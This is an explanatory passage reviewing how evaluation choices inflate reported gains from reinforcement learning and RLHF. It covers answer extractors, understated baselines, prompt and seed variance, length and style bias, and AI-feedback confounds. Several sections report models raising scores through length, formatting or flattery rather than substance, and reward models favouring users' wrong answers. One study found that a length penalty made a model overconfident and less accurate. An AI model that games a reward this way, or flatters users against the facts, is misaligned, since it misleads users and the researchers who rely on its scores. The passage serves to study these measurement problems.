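The explanations above assume that the gain is as large as reported. Shao and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 49.4% on MATH-500 before training. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports 64.3% for the same untrained model on the same test. If the higher figure is the fairer one, about half of the 29.1 points credited to correct rewards was available without training.

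A model's score also depends on the prompt, the text generation settings and the program that extracts the answer. Training can raise the score by adapting the model to those choices. Researchers can check for this without any training by rescoring stored responses or measuring the starting model more carefully.

### How a program finds an answer

An *answer extractor* is a program that searches a model's response for its final answer, so that another program can compare it with the answer key. Many extractors for mathematics search for a typesetting command that draws a box around the answer, while others search for a phrase such as "the answer is". If the extractor finds nothing, the response usually counts as wrong, even if it clearly states the right answer.

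Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly but boxes only half of those answers. An extractor that reads only boxed answers gives it a score of 30%. If training only teaches the model to box every answer, its score doubles to 60%.

In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured how often this happens with publicly released models. One question in ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, is about a runner's average speed. Qwen2.5-7B ended its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." A version that the SimpleRL-Zoo project had trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning ended with the letter B in a box. Both were right, but an extractor that accepts only boxed answers gave credit only to the trained model. Over 500 ARC-Challenge questions, the gain from training measured with that extractor was 30.6 points.

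Lyu then scored the same responses with a second, "fixed" extractor that treats both models alike. It accepts a letter in a box, after "the answer is" or "Answer:", alone on a line, or after "option" or "choice". If it finds none of these, the response counts as wrong. With this extractor the gain was only 9.8 points. Lyu defines

format gain = reported gain − gain under the fixed extractor,
format share = format gain / reported gain.

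Here the format gain is 30.6 − 9.8 = 20.8 points and the format share is 68%. Like the placebo share, this ratio is unreliable when its denominator, the reported gain, is small, so Lyu kept only comparisons where that gain was clearly positive. Lyu also required the fixed extractor to find answers in at least half of each model's responses, and at similar rates across the models compared.

### The result on four pairs of models

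Lyu's main result covers four pairs of models, each a 7-billion-parameter model and a version of it trained further on problems with checkable answers. Three pairs start from Qwen models and one from Mistral-7B. The tests were ARC-Challenge and two broad sets of exam questions, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, all multiple-choice. Because these tests lie outside the mathematics used in training, researchers often treat a gain on them as a sign that reasoning skills have transferred.

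Across 46 comparisons, the average gain was 22.5 points with the original extractors and 4.0 with the fixed extractor. Answer format therefore accounted for 82% of the reported gain, with a 95% interval from 77% to 87%. That share fell to 75% when Lyu included every comparison with a non-zero reported gain. Among the responses that the fixed extractor could read, 29.5% of the starting models' responses contained a box, compared with 66.9% of the trained models'. The starting models had mostly stated their answers in the text.

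The fixed extractor could itself be biased, so Lyu had two language models read 2,720 of the responses and a third settle their disagreements. These readers saw the question and the response, but not the answer key or which model had written the response. They agreed with 98.6% of the answers the extractor found. In about a tenth of the responses, they found an answer where the extractor had found none, and those answers were more often correct for the trained models, which lowered the format share to 77%. By the criteria Lyu had set in advance, the check was inconclusive about whether the readers and the extractor agree on the share. By either method, most of the gain comes from format, though no person has read the responses.

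The share depends heavily on the original extractor. These are the gains that different extractors found in the ARC-Challenge responses described above:

| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|
| Two box-only extractors | The last box | +30.6 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | A box or a stated answer | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math's extractor | The box, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
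| OpenAI's simple-evals | A line with "Answer:" | −1.8 |

Even 9.8 points is probably too high here. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the starting model's responses, and in 43 of those Qwen2.5-Math's extractor found the correct one. Most of these gave the chosen option in full on its own line, which the fixed extractor doesn't accept. On a sample of 80 questions, both models scored 90% when language models read their responses.

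The two box-only extractors account for 89% of the total reported gain behind the headline figure of 82%. In the comparisons that used Qwen2.5-Math's extractor, the format share was 56%. So the headline figure mainly reflects the use of box-only extractors on multiple-choice questions. Lyu wrote the prompts and chose to use these extractors on these tests, though the extractors' developers mostly don't use them this way.

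The result also failed to hold for a larger model. Lyu tested Qwen2.5-32B and a version of it trained with another recipe, DAPO. Lyu had declared beforehand that a format share below 40% would limit the finding to models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, and the share was 2% (interval −19% to 20%). Before DAPO training, the 32B model already boxed its answer in 99% of responses when the prompt asked for a box, compared with 42% for the smaller starting models, so training could improve its formatting very little. With only one pair of models, it isn't possible to tell whether the different result came from model size, the training recipe or something else.

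Lyu did not reproduce any published evaluation, so the 82% is not an estimate of how much published gains are inflated. The SimpleRL-Zoo team reported that training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MMLU score from 38.0% to 56.6%. On Lyu's responses, the score rose from 24.0% to 55.8% with a box-only extractor and from 53.6% to 57.4% with the fixed extractor. The three scores for the trained model are within 2 points of each other, while those for the starting model differ by almost 30. But with Qwen2.5-Math's extractor, on which the team based its own script, the score on Lyu's responses fell by 12.2 points. Measuring how much of the published gain comes from format would require new responses generated with the team's prompt and settings.

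### Format on mathematics tests

On mathematics questions that need a written answer, Lyu found almost no format gain with the box-only extractors. Both the starting and the trained models boxed at least 96% of the answers that the fixed extractor could read.

Wang and colleagues reached a similar result when they checked whether training on a single problem had merely taught Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to use the box. They had another language model judge whether each MATH-500 response contained the correct answer anywhere. During training, the proportion of responses with a box rose from 59.6% to 94.2%. Accuracy rose from 36.0% to 74.0% with the usual extractor and from 35.8% to 74.6% with the judge. By Lyu's definition, the format gain is −0.8 points.

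The untrained model was therefore not giving correct answers outside the box. Many of its responses may have contained no final answer, since the Qwen2.5-Math models tend to get stuck repeating themselves. Training could still have helped mainly by getting the model to finish its responses. Rewarding format alone raised the score to 65.0%, compared with 73.6% for rewarding correct answers on the same 1,209 problems, so most of the gain didn't require knowing which answers were right.

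### Starting scores that are too low

In the May 2025 essay *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning, including those by Shao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, and three that reward a model for its own confidence. They compared each paper's score for the untrained model with the official figure from Qwen's developers or with Hochlehnert and colleagues' standardised measurement. Most of the papers reported a much lower score. In several, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when the untrained model was measured properly.

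The higher figure for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 64.3%, comes from Hochlehnert and colleagues, who averaged three runs and chose the prompt and settings to suit the model. The next table shows Shao and colleagues' results recalculated from that baseline. The last two columns show each gain divided by the gain from correct rewards. For random rewards, this ratio is the placebo share.

| Reward | Final score | Gain from 49.4% | Gain from 64.3% | Share, from 49.4% | Share, from 64.3% |
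|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.5 | 29.1 | 14.2 | – | – |
| Majority vote | 76.5 | 27.1 | 12.2 | 93% | 86% |
| Incorrect | 73.5 | 24.1 | 9.2 | 83% | 65% |
| Random | 70.8 | 21.4 | 6.5 | 74% | 46% |
| Format | 63.2 | 13.8 | −1.1 | 47% | −8% |

A baseline that is 14.9 points too low adds 14.9 points to every reward's measured gain. This makes a useless reward look useful and pushes the ratio between any two rewards' gains towards 100%. Correct rewards beat random ones by 7.7 points with either baseline, but that lead is about a quarter of the total gain from correct rewards when measured from the low baseline and more than half when measured from the higher one.

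This calculation mixes two evaluation setups, since the final scores still come from Shao and colleagues. A better setup probably wouldn't also raise every trained model's score by 15 points, which would have to happen for the original gains to be right. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested three other models that different teams had trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning, and these scored between 76.5% and 79.4%, close to the 78.5% that Shao and colleagues report for correct rewards. A fairer test would run the original trained models under both setups. To make such checks possible, Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to publish their trained models and every response used to compute a reported score.

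The gap is even larger for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 41.6% before training in Shao and colleagues' experiments and 64.6% in Hochlehnert and colleagues' standardised evaluation. Shao and colleagues raised its score to 54.8% by training it on the single sail problem. That is 13.2 points above their baseline, but about 10 points below the untrained model's standardised score.

Chandak and colleagues concede that their comparison is not entirely fair, because some of the official figures they used came from prompts containing a few worked examples, while many of the papers tested their trained models without any. They argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a few examples in a prompt, which are easy to add.

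### Prompts, seeds and settings

Shao and colleagues used the default prompt that Qwen's developers supply for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the low starting score is not necessarily a mistake. The model does badly with that prompt, and many changes to the prompt raise its score, including meaningless ones.

In a follow-up post, the Spurious Rewards team (Shao and colleagues) replaced the default prompt with lorem ipsum, placeholder text unrelated to mathematics. The MATH-500 score rose by 19.4 points, to about 69%, without any training. That gain is almost as large as the 21.4 points from training with random rewards, and two-thirds of the gain from training with correct ones. The placeholder text also outperformed the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt and the one from *A Sober Look*.

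The placeholder text can't have taught the model any mathematics, so the model must already have had the ability. This supports the view that random rewards can bring out existing abilities, but it doesn't show that random rewards and a meaningless prompt work the same way. It also makes random-reward training weaker evidence of anything surprising about reinforcement learning in particular, because so many other disturbances raise the same score.

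Worked examples in the prompt can raise scores even more. When Wang and colleagues put their sail problem in the prompt as an example instead of training on it, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 51.0% to 75.4%. Training on the problem raised it to 79.2%, so the example alone produced 87% of the gain from training. Four examples chosen by Qwen's developers raised the score only to 59.2%. With the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the sail example raised the score from 36.0% to 59.0%, while training raised it much further, to 72.8%.

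Even with the prompt fixed, other details can produce differences as large as many published gains. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine reasoning models, varying one factor at a time:

- The random seed used to generate the responses changed scores on AIME 2024 by up to 15 points. The test has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points.
- The temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, also changed average scores by up to 15 points.
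- Running the same model on different computing clusters changed its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points, even after averaging over several seeds.
- Limiting the length of responses lowered scores, because some models ran out of space before reaching an answer.

Changing a model's numerical precision can also raise its score. Wang and colleagues' training software saved models in a more precise number format than the one Qwen's developers had used to release them. Saving Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B this way, before any training, raised its MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 39.6%. That 3.6-point increase could explain nearly all of the 3.8 points the model appeared to gain when Wang and colleagues removed every training term.

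Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging results over at least ten seeds on small tests. When they did this, some reported gains disappeared. The Open-RS developers, for example, had reported improvements of 10 to 15 points over a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On AIME 2024, Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 28.7% for the distilled model and 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% for the three Open-RS models, with standard deviations of about 5 to 8 points.

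The three models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B still beat it under the same evaluation, by 12 to 15 points on MATH-500 and by 10 to 15 on a set of olympiad problems. So reinforcement learning with correct rewards did improve this model, though by roughly half as much as it seemed to against the low baseline. But on the newer AIME 2025 questions, the trained models scored between 7.8% and 10.7%, which is not clearly better than the starting model's 8.7%.

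Shao and colleagues acknowledge that differences in prompts make absolute scores hard to compare between papers, and they report that their results hold across several prompts. Their main comparison also doesn't depend on the baseline, because all five rewards used the same starting model and evaluation. The criticism does affect estimates of how much each reward improved the model, and therefore of what fraction of the improvement needed correct answers.

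### What learning a format is worth

Better formatting can still be useful. If a company's software reads only boxed answers, a model that reliably boxes its answers is better for that company.

Training can also make a model more likely to answer at all. In Lyu's MMLU pilot, which used a different prompt, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave no readable answer in 45% of its responses before training and 24% after. The gain was 12.4 points with the fixed extractor, compared with a reported 18.0, so format accounted for only 31% of the reported gain under Lyu's definition. But when the extractor found an answer, the starting model was correct 55.8% of the time and the trained model 56.7%. Most of the 12.4 points came from answering more often, which Lyu's definition doesn't count as format. Users would welcome this change, but it isn't evidence of better reasoning.

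Such gains are smaller achievements partly because there may be easier ways to get them. The untrained 32B model used the box almost every time it was asked to, and showing Qwen2.5-Math-7B a single worked example gave most of the benefit of training on that example. A learned format is also useful only where somebody expects it. The simple-evals extractor looks for a line with "Answer:", which Lyu's prompts didn't request. In 14 of 25 comparisons it scored the trained model at 0%, mainly because the trained models put their answers in boxes. A researcher who relied on that extractor could have concluded that training had destroyed the models' ability to answer.

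## Response length and style in training from human preferences

When people or language models compare open-ended responses, longer and more elaborately formatted ones tend to win, so a training method can raise its score by changing length and style.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the benefit of RLHF comes from longer responses. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models that could already follow instructions with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. The preferences came from three datasets. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. Stack takes technical questions from Stack Exchange and treats upvotes as preferences. In RLCD, a language model wrote both the better and the worse reply in each dialogue, using a different prompt for each.

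### Comparing responses of similar length

Responses became longer on all three datasets, and the reward models gave longer responses higher scores. To separate the two effects, Singhal and colleagues sorted responses into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each bin. They then averaged these differences, giving more weight to bins with more responses:

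non-length gain = Σ (n_b / N) · (after_b − before_b),

where n_b is the number of responses in bin b, before and after training combined, and N is the total.

Suppose 100 responses from before training and 100 from after are sorted into two bins by length. Short responses have an average reward of 1 and long ones 3, both before and after. If training changes the mix from 80 short and 20 long to 20 short and 80 long, the average reward rises from 1.4 to 2.6, but neither bin has improved, so the non-length gain is zero. If training had also raised the average reward of long responses to 3.2, the total gain would be 1.36 and the non-length gain 0.1, about 7% of the total.

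| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens, before → after | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of the gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain came from longer responses. Singhal and colleagues suggest that Stack did better partly because its responses were already near the length limit, which left less to gain from writing more.

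The 2% figure is uncertain because WebGPT responses were so much longer after training that few bins contained responses from both models. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a stronger KL penalty, the part of the training objective that keeps a model close to its starting point. Lengths then overlapped more, and the share was 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD. A bin can also mix responses to different questions, so a 120-token response from after training may be compared with a response from before training to a question that needed 120 tokens anyway. The analysis also relies on the reward model's scores, which may differ from readers' judgments.

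### A reward for length alone

For a stronger test, Singhal and colleagues discarded the reward model and ran PPO with

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|.

With WebGPT's target of 156 tokens, any response of 117 tokens gets a reward of 0.75, whatever it contains. This reward is close to a placebo, but unlike flipping the preference labels, it keeps one known feature of the learned reward, length, and removes everything else.

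The table shows how often each method's responses beat those of the starting model, with the average number of tokens per response in brackets. For the last row, the researchers had the starting model write eight responses and kept the longest, without any training.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
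| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The placebo share of the length-only reward, measured from a 50% win rate, is 75% on WebGPT, 113% on Stack and 108% on RLCD. These shares are rough because each win rate comes from 500 prompts and has a standard error of about 2 points. The two shares above 100% therefore don't show that the length-only reward was better.

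"Matched" here means only that the two trained models had similar win rates against the starting model. The winners were determined by AlpacaFarm, which simulates human raters using OpenAI models. The trained models were not compared with each other, so they could still differ in quality.

Singhal and colleagues warn that the simulated raters may favour length. That can't be the whole explanation, because on WebGPT the longest-of-eight responses were longer than those from length-only training and still lost slightly more often than they won. Length-only training must have changed something besides length. They suspect the KL penalty, which discourages repetitive filler and may push the model to reach its target length by adding description. On RLCD, removing the penalty made responses much longer and cut the win rate from 64% to 51%. RLHF looks weakest on Stack, where choosing the longest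 of eight responses from the model before training gave nearly the same win rate as training it.

### From preference data to the judge

The preference data have only a mild bias toward longer responses. A rule that always picks the longer response would agree with the recorded preference 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. The reward models trained on these data have a much stronger bias. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward was 0.55 on Stack, 0.67 on RLCD and 0.72 on WebGPT, the dataset with the weakest length bias.

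Singhal and colleagues tracked individual training examples to find the reason. The reward models gave nearly equal scores to the two responses in most pairs. The pairs on which they became confident were mostly ones where the longer response was preferred, and when they were confidently wrong, they had mostly favored the longer response. If a model can't learn what distinguishes the responses in most pairs, a few easy pairs may determine what it learns.

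They also removed examples until longer and shorter responses won equally often. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, so it had apparently learned little besides length. On RLCD, the correlation with length hardly changed. But on Stack, the correlation disappeared while accuracy stayed at 61.9%, so a reward model can learn something other than length from some datasets. Training with the Stack reward model produced responses of 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's 203. These responses beat those from standard RLHF 57% of the time.

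Changing the optimisation step helped less. Singhal and colleagues tried stronger KL penalties, rescaled rewards, explicit length penalties and leaving long responses out of training. Wherever training still worked, responses were longer than the starting model's. Penalising length stopped the reward from rising on WebGPT and Stack.

Finally, length can also affect the evaluation. In AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark, a version of GPT-4 compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) tested the baseline model against itself with different prompts. Asking for as much detail as possible raised its win rate from 50.0% to 64.3%, while asking it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

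### Adjusting scores for length and style

Dubois and colleagues' remedy is a regression that predicts the judge's choices:

P(model wins) = logistic( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh((L_m − L_b) / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ).

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The first term is the general difference in strength between the model m and the baseline b. In the second term, L_m and L_b are the lengths of their responses, s is the typical size of the difference in length, and φ measures how much length affects this model's chances. The tanh function flattens out, so a very large difference in length counts for little more than a large one. The third term allows for the difficulty of instruction x.

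After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all instructions. The result estimates how often the model would win if its responses were as long as the baseline's. For example, if the strength term is −0.4, the instruction term is zero, φ is 0.8 and a response is s longer than the baseline's, the predicted chance of winning is 55% with the length term and 40% without it.

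The adjustment narrowed the baseline model's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It moved a June 2023 version of GPT-4, which writes short responses, up 20 places, while several open models trained on preferences fell 8 places. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on votes by real users, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

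The regression's predicted win rate is least reliable when a model's responses rarely match the baseline's length. Dubois and colleagues exploited this by cutting GPT-4's responses to a few characters, except for good ones about as long as the baseline's. The regression attributed the failures to short length and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of φ, the length coefficient, reduced this to 12.2%.

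Chatbot Arena also adjusts for length and style. Its users compare responses from two unnamed models, and a Bradley–Terry regression turns their votes into scores. In August 2024 the organisers added the differences in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold passages to that regression, as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains. They divide each difference by the sum of the two values, so that 20 extra tokens matter more in a 40-token response than in a 520-token one. Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. When they left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because long responses contain more lists.

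| Model | Overall rank, before → after | Rank on hard prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added controls for emoji and emotional tone. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time. The adjustment lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick and raised Claude 3.7. Length still had a coefficient of 0.238, about eight times that of a very positive tone.

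### A confound or part of the route

A longer response may be better because it contains more information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) make this objection in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* and support it with experiments on GPT-4's responses. A response pasted three times, which added length but no information, had a win rate below 50% against the original. Padding with broad, unrelated details also lowered the win rate, while asking for thorough coverage raised it. Hu and colleagues conclude that length affects the judge mainly by changing how much information a response contains.

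Hu and colleagues also asked people to vote. The table compares GPT-4's responses under three prompts with its ordinary responses. The "quality" prompt asks for detail, relevance and logic. For the last column, they replaced the ordinary responses with ones whose length fell in the same 200-word range as the response being tested.

| Prompt | Human votes | GPT-4 judge | Judge, length-controlled | Judge, matched lengths |
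|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 55.4% |
| Quality | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 57.8% |

The unadjusted judge's score was within about 5 points of the human votes, while the length-controlled score was up to 24 points away. Hu and colleagues cite this as evidence against length control, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because people voted on responses of different lengths and the adjusted score estimates what would happen at equal length. The last column tests that estimate better. For the quality prompt, the regression predicts no advantage at equal length, yet the responses won 57.8% of comparisons with others of similar length. The adjustment seems to have removed some real quality from the score here. However, the matched responses came from asking GPT-4 for a particular word count, which may have made them worse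 in other ways.

Whether to adjust for response length depends on whether length is a confounder or a *mediator*, a step through which the intervention works. RLHF makes responses longer, and longer responses win more often, so length is a mediator when comparing models before and after training. Dubois and colleagues treat it as a mediator, while LMSYS calls it a confounder.

For a mediator such as length, the unadjusted score measures the total effect of training, which matters to somebody who wants to know whether users will prefer the new model. The adjusted score estimates the direct effect, meaning the effect that remains when length can't change. That is closer to what a researcher needs when claiming that human preferences taught a model to be more accurate or more considerate. Singhal and colleagues' length-only model may have been more helpful, but its success undermines the claim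 that the learned preferences were responsible.

Estimating the direct effect raises the problem of confounding again, this time between length and preference. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question on which one model explains its steps. The explanation makes the response both longer and more likely to be right, so the regression may attribute the effect of the reasoning to length. The same thing can happen in preference data if careful writers produce responses that are both longer and more accurate. In that case length is a confound in the ordinary sense, and a reward model can learn to reward it as a proxy for care.

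Some gains mostly remain after adjusting for length. Hu and colleagues tested TÜLU 2, a family of open models, before and after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preferences without a separate reward model. Average responses grew from about 190 words to about 275. DPO raised win rates on ordinary AlpacaEval by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points at the three model sizes, and by 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points against references of similar length. Roughly 70% to 85% of the gain remained, far more than Singhal and colleagues found on WebGPT. However, Hu and colleagues measured a judge's win rates, while Singhal and colleagues measured a reward model's scores.

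### Lists, jargon and flattery

A regression on existing votes can't fully separate features that occur together. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) instead had a language model rewrite responses to strengthen one feature at a time. They then rewrote each result to remove the feature, so that both versions in a pair had been rewritten. For each of five features, they collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs and compared the majority vote with the choices of four reward models and three language-model judges.

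Averaged over the five features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Reward models disagreed with it more than 50% of the time on jargon and on vagueness (making many unspecific claims instead of a few specific ones). Models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people usually liked it too, and reward models disagreed with them in only about 15% of cases, so a strong preference for a feature is not enough to show a bias. Language-model judges stood out on flattery, choosing the more flattering response about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

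Some newer reward models have also overcorrected for length. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, had five reward models choose between a right and a wrong answer to school mathematics problems. The right answer was either concise (171 words on average) or verbose (477). The oldest model picked the right answer more often when it was verbose. Several recent models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, picked it more often when it was concise, and sometimes chose a wrong answer over a verbose right one.

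Fein and colleagues found flattery harder to remove than length bias. They used only questions that a reward model could answer correctly by itself, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five models favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Subtracting a single direction from a model's activations reduced the length bias, but doing the same for flattery also reduced agreement with users who were right. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) compared 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of many prompts containing a misconception. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on a significant portion of the prompts. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a reward model fitted to an AI's preferences rewarded sycophancy even though the written principles guiding that AI discouraged it.

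*BiasReducer* (2026) lists seven of these features for testing reward models, including emoji, hedging and confident language. The problem extends to the judges that researchers use to compare alignment methods. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that these judges' preferences don't correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

### Holding length constant during training

If longer responses were the only source of the gains, preventing the increase should remove them. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, tested a method called GR³, which changes the reward R in GRPO to

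R / (1 + α · length / average length of the group).

Dividing the reward means that a response with no reward gains nothing by being short. Subtracting a fixed penalty for each token would let a poor response earn reward just for brevity. For chat, α was only 0.00133, so a response of twice the average length lost about 0.13% more reward than an average one. Within a group, even that small difference can determine which of two otherwise nearly equal responses scores higher.

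The study trained two Qwen3 models with a learned reward model. Its AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled, but its scores on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts with responses graded by a language-model judge, are not.

| Model and training | Arena-Hard | Tokens on Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, start | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, plain GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 |
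| Qwen3-8B, GR³ | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, start | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, plain GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, GR³ | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 |

With GR³, the 8B model gained 15.6 points on Arena-Hard while its responses grew by seven tokens on average, so longer responses can't explain the gain. Plain GRPO doubled the length of the model's responses and produced a slightly smaller gain. Adjusting for length can make a large difference. After plain GRPO, the 4B model scored 19 points higher on Arena-Hard but 6 points lower on length-controlled AlpacaEval, although the two tests also use different prompts.

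The responses could have changed in style even though their length stayed constant. The reward model was one of the five that Fein and colleagues tested, and it had favoured users' wrong answers in 31% of cases. The study includes no placebo reward and no human votes for these models, so some of the 15.6 points could come from tone or flattery.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found a side effect of this kind with the same reward model. They trained a small Llama model with GRPO, subtracting a penalty for each token, and ran four seeds at each penalty strength. The strongest penalty shortened responses from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's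 level. One likely reason is that hedging takes words and reward models tend to score it badly, so a model penalized for length drops it first.

The usual checks would not show whether a correction removed a bias or replaced it with another. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on a fixed set of responses can show this, even if the true quality of every response is known, because the difference appears only in what the model writes after training. They recommend using the corrected reward to train at least two different starting models or select their responses, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside accuracy. They surveyed 30 published correction methods and found none with enough reported evidence to establish that it had removed a bias without introducing another.

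## Ablations of AI feedback, preference labels and safety benchmarks

An alignment method usually has several parts, and ablations can show which of them a good final score depends on.

### AI feedback and a stronger teacher

Human preferences are expensive to collect, so many developers use reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a strong language model, rather than a person, chooses between responses. RLAIF normally follows supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. As Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, popular open recipes used a different model for each step. GPT-3.5 wrote the examples, and the stronger GPT-4 gave the feedback. An improvement after the second step could therefore come from learning preferences or from training on a stronger model's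 output.

To separate the two, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 write examples as well. All their runs used about 46,000 single-turn instructions from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. They trained models from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families. For plain fine-tuning, a model imitated responses to all the instructions. For RLAIF, it imitated responses to 10% of them and then learned from preferences on the other 90%, using DPO. The split put RLAIF at little disadvantage, because fine-tuning on all the examples was barely better than fine-tuning on a tenth. GPT-4 then compared each trained model with an older OpenAI model on AlpacaEval.

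When GPT-3.5 wrote the training examples, feedback from GPT-4 could raise the win rate by more than 10 points, although Llama 7B gained much less. But models trained only on GPT-4's examples did as well or better. When GPT-4 supplied both the examples and the feedback, the feedback added little or nothing. Replacing GPT-4 with Claude gave the same pattern.

The feedback improved the models trained on GPT-3.5's examples, but they could have got most of the same improvement by imitating GPT-4. The teacher's strength was a confound in the original recipes and accounts for nearly all of the apparent advantage of reinforcement learning.

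The comparison favoured RLAIF because the same model, with the same prompt, gave the feedback and judged the results. It also favoured plain fine-tuning, because GPT-4 may prefer responses that imitate its own style and because Sharma and colleagues tried three learning rates for fine-tuning but only one for DPO.

To investigate Llama 7B's weak result, they swapped preference data between it and Mistral 7B. Llama 7B won 45.0% of comparisons after training on preferences over its own responses and 47.6% after training on preferences over Mistral 7B's. Mistral 7B won 71.1% with its own data and 68.5% with Llama's. Each figure has a standard error below 2 points, so the starting model mattered far more than whose responses the critic had compared.

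A simulation by Sharma and colleagues suggests why imitation can work better than feedback. They ranked 100 possible responses by quality. The teacher's responses fell around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. The student learned either from 500,000 of the teacher's responses or from 500,000 comparisons between pairs of its own. Imitation led to better responses on average, because the student's pairs contained hardly any good responses to reinforce. Feedback could work better if the student sometimes produced better responses than the teacher usually did. The researchers also warn against extending their result to human feedback, because people may recognise a detailed, careful answer more readily than they write one, and the benefits of RLHF over human-written examples are well documented.

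### The principles in Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless without human labels for harm. They wrote a constitution of 16 principles. In the first stage, a model responds to a harmful request, criticises its response according to a randomly chosen principle, and revises it. After up to four rounds of criticism and revision, another model learns to imitate the revisions. In the second stage, an AI judge uses a randomly chosen principle to pick the less harmful of two responses, and its choices are used to train a reward model.

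The researchers ran two ablations of the first stage, scoring revised responses with a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on human judgements of harmlessness. Increasing the number of principles had no significant effect on the score. Skipping the critique and asking directly for a revision generally lowered the score for smaller models but made no noticeable difference for large ones. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than the original responses. A large model can apparently remove harmful content when asked, without first explaining what is wrong.

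These scores don't show that the content of a constitution is unimportant, because many of the 16 principles are similar and one of them asks the model to remove essentially everything harmful, unethical or illegal. Adding more principles to that one changes the instruction very little. The scores also describe revised responses, not models trained on them. Bai and colleagues expected a longer constitution to produce more varied responses, which would help in the second stage, but they didn't study this quantitatively.

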